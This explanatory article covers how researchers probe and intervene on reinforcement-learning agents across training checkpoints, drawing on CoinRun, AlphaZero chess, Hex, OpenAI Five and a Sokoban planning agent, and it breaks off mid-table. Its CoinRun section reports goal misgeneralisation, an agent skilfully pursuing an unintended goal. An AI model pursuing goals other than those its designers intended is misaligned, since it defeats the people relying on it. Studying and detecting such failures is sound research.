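# Reading the internals of reinforcement-learning agents as they train

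## Background: learning from reward and looking inside a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models to reason. The agent is usually a neural network. Its designers choose the reward and the training procedure, but they do not directly specify what the network learns. An agent may learn to recognise objects, to plan ahead, or to pursue something its designers never intended, and the amount of reward it collects does not always show which. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the network itself, and some do so repeatedly during training.

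### An agent in a maze

Suppose a network, called the agent, controls a simulated mouse in a maze that contains a piece of cheese. At each time step the agent receives an observation (here a picture of the maze) and produces an action: up, down, left or right. The simulator moves the mouse and returns a reward, say 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, and the next one starts in a new maze.

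The policy is the mapping from what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. The network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, determine this mapping. Before training, the mouse might move in each direction about a quarter of the time. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a maze agent that observes only what is in front of it, not the whole maze. The same view of a door could come from many places, each of which calls for a different action, so the agent needs a running estimate of where it is. This is one reason for a network to hold information that its current input does not contain.

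The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return from time t is

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps contributes 0.84. The shorter route is better only because of this small difference. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, and a mouse in the middle of the maze would have no reason to prefer one direction to another.

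The value function is the agent's estimate of future reward from a given state. For a competent mouse, it looks like a heat map of the maze, close to 1 beside the cheese and lower with every step away. Many agents learn a policy and a value function together, and researchers call these the actor and the critic. "Value" here means predicted reward, which is different from an agent's values, meaning what it tends to pursue across situations, including ones it never trained on. The two diverge in an experiment described below.

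Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the expected return of the current policy. Suppose the shortest route takes 15 steps and the mouse, early in training, always takes 100. Its return is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 and its regret is 0.86 − 0.37 = 0.49. Once it has cut the trip to 17 steps, its regret is about 0.02. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) measures performance by regret rather than return because regret per step shrinks as the agent learns.

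To study that process, a researcher saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The researcher can then put the mouse from each checkpoint, clumsy or expert, in the same maze and compare the networks as well as the routes.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) first divides reinforcement-learning algorithms into model-based and model-free. A model-based agent has a component, called a model, that predicts which state of the environment will follow an action. Designers can supply the model, as with the game rules AlphaZero uses in its search, or the agent can learn it, as MuZero does. A model-free agent has no component designed to predict, for example, where a left turn would take the mouse. Its training adjusts a policy or a value function directly.

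The label "model-free" describes what the designers built, but the network may have learned more than that. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model-free agent can learn decision-time planning, which is choosing an action by forming possible action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Agents of this type were already known to behave as if they planned. For example, they did better when they had extra computing time before a move. But a good set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so the researchers had to examine the network itself.

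### Activations, directions and probes

When the network receives a picture of the maze, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. The activations change with every observation, while the weights change only during training updates. A layer with d units produces a vector g of d activations, which can be pictured as a point in a d-dimensional activation space.

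*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, describes many units that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so a unit's activity often can't be read as a sign of one thing, such as cheese or a wall. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in activation space. On this view, a concept such as "the cheese is on the left" corresponds to a direction, and the further the point g lies along it, the more strongly the network represents the concept. A direction need not line up with any single unit, and a space of d dimensions has room for many more than d directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so a network could hold more concepts than it has units. This view is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as an approximation that works in some settings, and they cite concepts that no single direction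 captures.

The linear probe is the standard way to look for such a direction. Say a researcher wants to know whether the mouse's network encodes the side on which the cheese lies. She runs the agent through several thousand positions, records the activations g at one layer, and labels each position "left" or "right". Then she fits one vector w_k for each class k, so that the correct class tends to get the highest score:

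l_k = w_k · g

The score l_k is the logit for class k. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. For example, with made-up activations g = (2, −1, 0.5) and vectors w_left = (1, 0, 2) and w_right = (0, 1, −1), the logits are 3 and −1.5, which softmax converts into a 99% probability for "left". Fitting the probe does not change the agent's weights. The probe is tested on positions that were not used to fit it.

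Probes are kept simple because a large enough classifier could compute the answer itself, and its success would then be no evidence about the agent. The smallest probes that Bush and colleagues used took 32 activations as input and had five output classes, which requires only 160 weights. The researchers also trained baseline probes on the raw observation. Such a control matters in the mouse example because the cheese is visible in the picture. If a probe trained on the picture alone does just as well as one trained on the activations, the activation probe's success reveals nothing about what the network computes.

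### From correlation to cause

Even a probe that easily beats its baseline shows only that the information is present in the activations. The later layers may never use it. The probe may instead have learned to detect something else that varies with the concept. If the cheese sat in the top right corner of every maze in the researcher's data, a direction that encodes "towards the top right corner" would predict the cheese's position perfectly, and the probe's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

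To show causation, she has to intervene by changing the activations and seeing what the agent does. With the cheese on the right, she adds a multiple of w_left − w_right to g and lets the rest of the network run normally. If the mouse now turns left, and an equally large push in a random direction does not change its route, then this direction affects the choice of action. If the mouse's route stays the same, the probe probably found something that the policy does not rely on at that point, although another part of the network may have compensated for the change. Barez and colleagues draw the boundary of "mechanistic" interpretability at intervention. They treat an ordinary probe as descriptive, and as part of a causal analysis only when researchers use its direction to intervene. Bush and colleagues built their procedure around intervention. They first probed for concepts that a planner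 would need, then checked whether the decoded concepts formed plans and whether the agent revised bad ones, and finally altered the plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

Researchers have found a single direction in language models that they can adjust to make the models refuse more or less often. Barez and colleagues point out that the success of this intervention does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

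A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces a particular behaviour. It is drawn as a graph whose nodes are units, layers or directions and whose edges carry information from one node to the next. In the mouse's network, a circuit might run from a cheese detector, through a comparison with the mouse's own position, to the output for "left". Researchers use probes to test whether the network encodes something, and circuits to describe how the network computes it and where the result goes.

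A sparse autoencoder helps when nobody knows which concepts to look for. It is a second network, which rewrites the activations g as a much longer list z in which only a few entries, or features, are active at a time, and then rebuilds g from that list. Its training penalises two things at once, the rebuilding error and the total size of the entries in z:

loss = ‖g − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here D is the decoder, which reconstructs the activations, and λ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a feature and guesses what it represents. The guess can be wrong, and some features have no effect on behaviour, so features too need to be tested by intervention before anyone can call them causes of behaviour.

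### CoinRun, or competence in the service of the wrong goal

The best-known reason to look inside an agent, rather than just watch it, comes from a small video-game agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode; nothing else gives a reward. The agent learned from screen pixels over 200 million time steps and 100,000 automatically generated levels. In all of these levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

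After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin at random places in the level. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. The reward was well chosen, since the agent received it only for getting the coin, as the designers wanted.

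They also define goal misgeneralisation formally. For the path τ that the agent follows in the new situation, p_agt(τ) is its probability if something pursuing one of many possible rewards produced it, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if a fixed rule with no goal did. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The test worked on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that headed efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The researchers concede that nobody can do this calculation for a game the size of CoinRun, so they judge that case more simply from what the agent did.

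The agent's goal could have been "go right" or "go to the wall at the end", since both fit the result. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

| What the agent might pursue | Training levels | Coin moved | End wall permeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Runs to the right-hand end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
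| The end wall | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end | Stays at the wall |
| Moving right | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end | Passes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Ran to the right-hand end | Mostly ran to the right-hand end | Passed through the wall |

In the training levels, all three goals call for the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so nobody could have distinguished them from a reward curve or footage of training. The training process adjusts the weights only in response to reward, so it could not favour one goal for earning more. The agent presumably learned to "go right" because that is easier to learn than "find the coin". When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test.

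The critic's value estimates were highest when the character stood at the end wall, before passing through, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy went right rather than tracking the coin, so inferring the agent's goal from its value function would have given the wrong answer. The usual retelling leaves out that the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated the coin as invisible would have, so the coin probably had some influence on its behaviour.

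Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in the mouse, which they trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze task, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call that a mistake, because nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered.

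Better behavioural tests revealed a lot about agents in CoinRun, but somebody had to think of each rival explanation before testing it. The tests also leave open what "goal" means inside the network. A policy that moves right might contain a state that represents a destination, which researchers have since looked for in maze agents, or it might be a set of habits with no such state. Checkpoints, probes and interventions let researchers examine more directly what the network encodes at each stage of training and whether that encoding determines what the agent does.

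## Probing the same network at many points in training

A probe on a finished agent can show that its network encodes a concept, but not when in training it began to do so. The mouse's network might encode which side the cheese is on long before the mouse can steer towards it, or only once its routes are nearly perfect. To find out, a researcher repeats the test on every checkpoint and compares the scores. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) did this on a large scale with a network that plays chess, and most of the detail below comes from it.

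### The procedure

1. Choose the concepts. Each one is a function that takes the agent's input and returns a number or a yes-or-no answer, so that a program can label thousands of positions automatically.
2. Save checkpoints throughout training, including one from before the first update.
3. Fix one set of inputs, run every checkpoint on it, and record the activations at every layer.
4. Train a fresh probe for each concept at each layer of each checkpoint.
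5. Score each probe on inputs that it did not see while it was being fitted, and plot the scores against training time and depth in the network.

The inputs need to be the same for every checkpoint because agents of different skill end up in different places. In a maze, an unskilled agent would mostly supply pictures of the dead ends near its starting point, while a skilled one would supply pictures of the direct route. If each checkpoint supplied its own pictures, the probe could score better on a later checkpoint just because those pictures were easier to label. The drawback of a fixed set is that an early checkpoint may never have encountered situations like those in it.

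Each checkpoint needs new probes because training changes the weights, and the direction that encodes a concept can change with them. A probe from step 10,000 might fail at step 100,000 even though the network still encodes the concept. Researchers can also reuse an old probe to test whether the direction has changed. With 12 checkpoints and 20 layers, each concept requires 240 probes, although each probe takes little compute to train.

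### Controls

Suppose the concept is "the shortest route to the cheese starts with a left turn". The scores in this table are invented. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right.

| Where the probe reads | Step 0 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 | Step 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
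| Layer 4 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Layer 8 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The top row is the first control, a probe on the raw input. Its scores are the same in every column because the pictures never change. Some concepts would score near 1 in this row. In chess, for instance, a linear probe can compute the difference in the number of pawns by adding up squares on the board, so a high score for that concept deeper in the network would be little evidence of learning.

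The first column is the second control, a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its layers still mix the input in many ways, and a probe can sometimes find a useful mixture. That is why layer 4 reaches 0.18 before any training. The evidence of learning is the rise from 0.18 to 0.55 in layer 4 and from 0.15 to 0.81 in layer 8.

McGrath and colleagues include both controls in their plots, with the raw input as layer zero and the random network as training step 0. As a further check, they trained probes on random labels, and these scored zero everywhere. A probe with enough weights can memorise random labels for the positions it is fitted on, but it can't predict them for new positions.

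Testing on held-out data guards against memorisation more generally, provided the test positions are new. The researchers removed duplicate positions before splitting their data into training, validation and test sets. For mazes, it would also make sense to keep all the images from one maze in the same set, since consecutive steps look almost alike.

The last control is the size of the probe. A layer of AlphaZero has thousands of activations, so even a linear probe has thousands of weights. McGrath and colleagues limited it by penalising the weights during fitting:

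w* = argmin over w of L(g_w(z_d), c(z_0)) + λ|w|

Here z_0 is the input position, c(z_0) is the true value of the concept, z_d is the list of activations at depth d, and L is the squared error of the probe g_w. The term λ|w| penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. This pushes most weights to zero, so the probe is sparse and uses relatively few activations. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one whose probe predicted best on data left out of the fit.

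### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move (its policy) and a forecast of the game's result (its value function). Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, uses the network to evaluate them, and revises the move probabilities. Training pushes the network's move probabilities towards the revised ones and its forecast towards the actual result.

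McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, and treated each of its 20 blocks of layers as one layer. Their training run lasted 1 million steps of 4,096 positions each, and the self-play games switched to an updated network every 1,000 steps.

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written human chess knowledge into its evaluation function. Stockfish gives separate scores for material (the worth of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety and threats, as well as a total. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen or has a pawn pinned to the king.

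The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games. They trained probes for continuous-valued concepts on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with each answer, which left at least 50,363 for training even for rare concepts. They rescaled accuracy on these concepts so that guessing, which is right 50% of the time, scores zero. For continuous-valued concepts, the score was r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for. If a concept has a variance of 1 and the probe's average squared error is 0.4, then r² is 0.6.

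The researchers present the results in "what–when–where plots". Each plot covers one concept (what) and shows the probe's score against the training step (when) and the layer (where).

In many of the plots, scores are low for the raw input and the untrained network, and they stay low in every layer until about step 32,000. After that, they rise steeply through the first layers and level off, typically by layer 10. So a large group of concepts became readable in about the first 3% of training, though the network had already processed about 131 million training positions by then, counting repeats.

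A rise in r² means that the network has made a concept easier to extract, not that it has added information about it. Every concept in the study can be calculated exactly from the board position, so the input already contains all the information. McGrath and colleagues connect r² to predictive V-information, a formal measure of the information available to an observer with limited computing ability. For an observer restricted to linear functions, this measure is proportional to the r² of the best such function. When the plot for king safety rises, the network has begun to arrange its activations so that a weighted sum can recover king safety.

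The levelling-off after layer 10 also needs some care. Each block of the network adds its output to what it received:

z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

A result from layer 8 therefore carries forward by default, even if no later block uses it. The researchers conclude that the network computes these concepts in the earlier layers, and that the later layers choose moves or compute something that isn't on their list of concepts.

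As training went on, Stockfish's threats score became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. The network may have replaced a textbook concept with a better one of its own, or it may equally have kept the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. The plots fit both explanations, so a falling probe score is poor evidence that an agent has lost a concept.

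McGrath and colleagues also examined the errors of the layer-10 probe for Stockfish's total score after a million training steps, looking at the worst 0.05%, or about 15 positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the pieces as they stand, whereas the activations seem to reflect the coming capture. The researchers found this difference, which a high r² would have hidden, only by going through the positions one by one.

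They also trained AlphaZero a second time from a different random seed, and the concepts emerged in much the same way, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one set of starting weights. But both runs used the same network design and self-play method, so they don't show that another kind of agent would learn these concepts at the same stage, or at all. Self-play also makes the timing hard to explain. The training games change as the network improves, so a burst of new concepts might come from a change in the network or in the games it learns from.

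Researchers including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared AlphaZero's openings over the course of training with those in databases of human games. AlphaZero did not retrace the history of human chess, because early in training it tried different openings from those people first favoured and played a wider variety of moves.

### From concepts to the value function

A probe can score well for king safety even if king safety has no effect on the network's output. McGrath and colleagues came closer to testing for an effect by predicting the network's value output from the concepts, repeating the regression at successive checkpoints. A large weight on a concept means that the value output tends to rise or fall with that concept when the other concepts stay the same.

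Material dominated the network's evaluation early in training, and king safety and mobility came to matter later. In a position where White is a pawn ahead but has an exposed king, an early checkpoint would therefore tend to favour White because of the pawn, while a later one would give more weight to the danger to the king.

This order is similar to the one in which people usually learn chess. Material may come first because it is simple to compute and very useful for predicting who will win. The weights still describe a correlation, however, and the concepts overlap. A side with more pieces usually has more moves, for example, so the regression has to divide the credit between them somehow. The value output is also only one of the network's two outputs, and, as in CoinRun, a concept that explains an agent's forecasts may not explain its actions.

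### Hex, and the gap between search and network

In 2022, other researchers ran similar tests on an AlphaZero-style agent that plays the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of six-sided cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite edges. The rules are far simpler than those of chess, but the game has well-understood patterns that can serve as concepts.

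Their most useful finding was that Monte Carlo tree search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. This fits how such agents learn, since the network trains to imitate the results of the search. The finding also limits what the chess plots can show. A probe on a checkpoint tests only the network, but the agent that plays is the network and the search together, and it may already act on a concept that no probe can find in the activations.

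The Hex agent encoded short-term endgame concepts best in its final layers and long-term planning concepts best in its middle layers. Probing only the last layer would have underestimated how well the network encoded the long-term concepts. So for both games, the choice of layer matters about as much as the choice of checkpoint.

### OpenAI Five: forecasts or plans?

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) followed a much larger agent through training three years before the chess study. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's bases, and it beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. The agent was model-free, and its design did not separate long-term strategy from the next movement or attack.

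The system's main technical account, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes a copy of the same network for each of the five characters. The network is built around a 4,096-unit LSTM, a kind of network that passes a set of activations from one time step to the next and so has a memory. The game runs at 30 frames per second, and the agent acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. A match lasted about 40 minutes on average.

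Raiman and colleagues first examined the embeddings, the vectors in which the network stores what it has learned about each item, action and character. They paired actions that have similar effects in the game and measured each pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the start of training, the matched pairs were no more alike than any others. By about step 5,000 they had begun to be more similar than other pairs, and their similarity grew until about step 30,000. The average over all pairs stayed near 0.03 throughout, so the embeddings had not all become more alike. This method compares learned weights directly and so needs no probe, but it shows only that the network treats two actions as related.

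The second method was closer to probing. The researchers trained small networks, which they called hidden state decoders, to predict events from the LSTM's activations. The events included the destruction of a tower by the agent's own team, an enemy attack on one of its buildings, and a character's arrival at some part of the map. The label for each moment was

y_t = max(γ·y_{t+1}, x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is thus close to 1 just before the event and shrinks with every step further back. With the γ that the researchers used, 1 − 1/900, an event 450 steps away gives a label of about 0.61.

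Labels like these normally require the rest of the game, but OpenAI Five trained on slices of only 34 seconds. The researchers therefore used the decoder's own prediction at the end of each slice in place of the unseen remainder of the game. Value functions learn from incomplete episodes in the same way.

They then compared decoders for different checkpoints on 1,000 games of self-play. Predictions of the team's own objectives peaked by version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives improved until version 56,000, the last one tested. Decoders for later versions also predicted events correctly further in advance. In the first game against OG, the decoder predicted an attack on the enemy's central towers 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In the second game, it predicted an attack on a tower and dropped the prediction when an enemy character arrived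 to defend it.

Raiman and colleagues found evidence that the LSTM's activations contain information that helps to predict what will happen 30 to 90 seconds later. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the agent planned that far ahead. A knowledgeable spectator who sees five characters walking towards a tower can predict an attack on it without having planned one. The decoders also predicted the enemy's objectives, which the agent could forecast but not choose. If a decoder can succeed there without a plan, its success with the team's own objectives doesn't show that the agent planned them.

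The controls were also looser than those in the later chess study. The decoders had several layers, so they could do some of the computation themselves, and the researchers did not report how well a decoder would do on the raw observation. They also didn't test whether altering the activations would make the team attack a different tower. Bush and colleagues later addressed these problems in their Sokoban study, although with a much smaller agent.

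### Saliency maps of five agents in CoinRun

Most of this work follows one agent, so it can't show how far the result depends on the training method. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares five kinds of agent on CoinRun. Two, DQN and PPO, used standard methods that learn from the game's reward. The other three also received a reward for curiosity. One of these, ICM, received more reward when the next state differed from its internal model's prediction, which drew it towards parts of the game it hadn't yet learned to predict.

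Pandev made saliency maps at five points between the start of training and step 995,000. A saliency map estimates which parts of the picture most influenced the network's output. The maps for ICM gradually concentrated on platform edges and collectable objects, while those for DQN stayed diffuse. DQN also earned consistently little reward, so its maps may be diffuse just because it hadn't learned the game.

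A saliency map shows where in the image the network is sensitive, but not what concept it has formed there. An agent that treats the coin as a goal and one that treats it as an obstacle could produce the same bright spot. Pandev also reports that the curiosity-driven agents had better-organised internal representations, but this result comes from a separate network trained on the game frames each agent collected, so it measures what the agents saw rather than their activations. The project covered only 10 levels and 1 million steps per agent, a small fraction of what Langosco and colleagues used, so its ranking of training methods is at most a suggestion for further tests.

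### Unused and untested concepts

None of these studies established that an agent used a concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs find correlation and not causation.

A network may encode a concept before it begins to use it. Suppose that probes detect the cheese's position from step 50,000 onwards, but the mouse first follows the cheese at step 300,000. The policy may have started using the information only then, or it may have used it all along but lacked another skill it needed to follow the cheese. Intervening on the final checkpoint tests only the final policy, so the researcher would also have to intervene at earlier checkpoints to distinguish these cases.

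A probing study can also test only for the concepts on its list. AlphaZero's list was long and drew on centuries of human chess, but most of the scores had levelled off by layer 10 of 20, so the probes reveal little about what the second half of the network does. Some of it must be choosing moves, and some may be computing concepts that people have no name for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for such concepts.

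## How plans appear in a Sokoban agent's activations

Bush and colleagues tested whether their agent acted on what they had decoded, which the chess and Dota 2 studies had not done. Their agent was smaller, and it played a puzzle where a plan has an obvious form, a route for each box. They also probed the agent at intervals during training to see when the plans appeared.

### The puzzle and the agent

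In Sokoban, the agent moves around walls on a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, as long as no wall or other box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The version in this study has an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 more when all four are in place. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

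The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out as a grid. In this agent, each layer's memory (its cell state) holds 32 activations for every square of the board, and each update combines a square's activations with those of its neighbours. There are three such layers, and the network runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick:

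s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n−1}), for n = 1, 2, 3

Here i_t is the encoded picture of the board at step t, s_{t,n} is the memory after tick n, and s_{t,0} is the memory left over from the previous step. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, and every layer also receives a summary of the whole grid, so information can cross the board quickly.

The agent is model-free and, unlike AlphaZero, has no search built around its network. The researchers trained it on 900,000 levels for 250 million transitions, each consisting of one move and its result. After training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

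### Planning without an explicit world model

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually say that an agent plans if it consults a world model to choose its actions. That definition excludes a model-free agent from the start. Bush and colleagues replaced it with three conditions:

1. The agent forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
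3. The plans influence what it does.

The conditions allow any part of the network to make the predictions, by any method, but they exclude some agents that look like planners. A network that recalled a memorised route for each familiar arrangement of boxes would have something like a plan, but would not evaluate it. The conditions also exclude a network that works out a good route and then chooses its moves by rules of thumb that ignore the route.

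### Two concepts on a small board

The researchers guessed that a planner in this game would keep track of individual squares, because what happens to a square depends mostly on its neighbours. They defined two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

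Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that the event will not happen again in the episode. (One passage in the paper describes the first concept by the side the agent comes from, which would reverse the labels. The direction of movement fits the paper's interventions better.)

For example, on a 3-by-3 board with no inner walls, the agent might start at the middle left, with the box in the centre and the target at the top right. The shortest solution has four moves. The agent goes right, pushing the box to the middle right. It then walks down and right to get below the box, and goes up, pushing the box onto the target. The table gives the labels before the first move, with the agent's approach direction first and the box's push direction second.

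| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | never / never | never / never | never / never (target) |
| Middle | never / never (agent) | right / right (box) | up / up |
| Bottom | never / never | down / never | right / never |

After the first move, both labels for the centre square change to "never", since neither the agent nor the box will be there again.

These labels depend on the agent's choice of route as well as the board. The agent could also solve the level in six moves by going below the box, pushing it up, walking round to its left and pushing it right. The box labels would then be "up" in the centre and "right" at the top centre. So a probe that predicts the labels is predicting what this particular agent will do, and nobody can check the prediction until the episode ends.

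### Scoring the probes

On the small board, seven of the nine box labels are "never". A probe that always answered "never" would be 78% accurate and would know nothing about the plan. The imbalance is worse in the real data, where the published scores imply that roughly nine squares in ten have the box label "never". The researchers therefore used macro F1. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

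F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the five classes' F1 scores, so "left" counts as much as "never". If the test data consisted of the small board in all its rotations, the probe that always predicts "never" would have an F1 of 0.875 for "never" and 0 for each direction, which gives a macro F1 of 0.175.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Some probes used only the activations at the square in question, and others used the 3-by-3 patch around it. The scores below are averages of the class scores that Bush and colleagues report.

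| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3-by-3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is a weak comparison because it receives only the contents of one square, such as a wall or a box, and no information about where the nearest target is. Its low score shows that the network has brought information about the rest of the board to each square, which any network that plays well might do. Comparing probe sizes is more informative. Including the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score but adds little to the score from the activations, so most of the information about a square's future is already stored in the activations at that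 square.

The researchers also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of timed moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but beat their baseline only modestly. The agent seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list of timed moves, although this test would have missed a list that linear probes can't read.

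### How the plans form

The decoded labels, drawn on the board as arrows, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but later steps usually correct them. The box routes contain fewer mistakes than the agent's own routes, so Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent works out the box routes first and adds its own movements where needed.

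The researchers followed the arrows from tick to tick in levels they had designed to make the process easy to see. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until the two met. Several routes could grow in the same tick. They compare this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, which is efficient when both ends of a route are known.

Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes from cases where its plans changed. In one level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows for that route disappeared and arrows for a longer route replaced them. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one of the routes later switched to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a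 planned route mid-episode, the agent formed a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent sometimes took it and sometimes kept to the old route.

These are selected examples, and they don't show how often the agent revises a bad plan or what computation rejects it. In a quantitative test, the researchers forced the agent to stay still for five "thinking steps" at the start of an episode, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the macro F1 of the decoded plan rose at every layer, meaning that the plan came to match more closely what the agent later did. The researchers treat this as an improvement in the plan, but it would also happen if the agent were settling on one of two equally good routes.

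A test on corridor levels avoids this problem by measuring success instead. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. The obvious first push puts the nearer box on its target and seals the corridor. If the network searches back from the far end, longer corridors should take more ticks, and they did. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. A rule of thumb such as "never block a corridor" would not obviously need more time in longer corridors.

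### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers added the probes' own vectors to the cell state. If w_k is a probe's vector for class k, the activations g at square (x, y) become

g′_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + α·w_k

with the strength α set to 1 in the main experiment. On the small board, one could try to make the agent use the six-move solution by adding the box vector for "never" at the middle right and the one for "up" in the centre.

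The main tests used two types of level, with 200 levels of each type made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one of the boxes to a target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short option at every step, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long option until the agent had made that move. A test counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long option. For comparison, the researchers also used random vectors scaled to a similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over five sets of vectors.

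| Level type and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut, trained | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box-Shortcut, random | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

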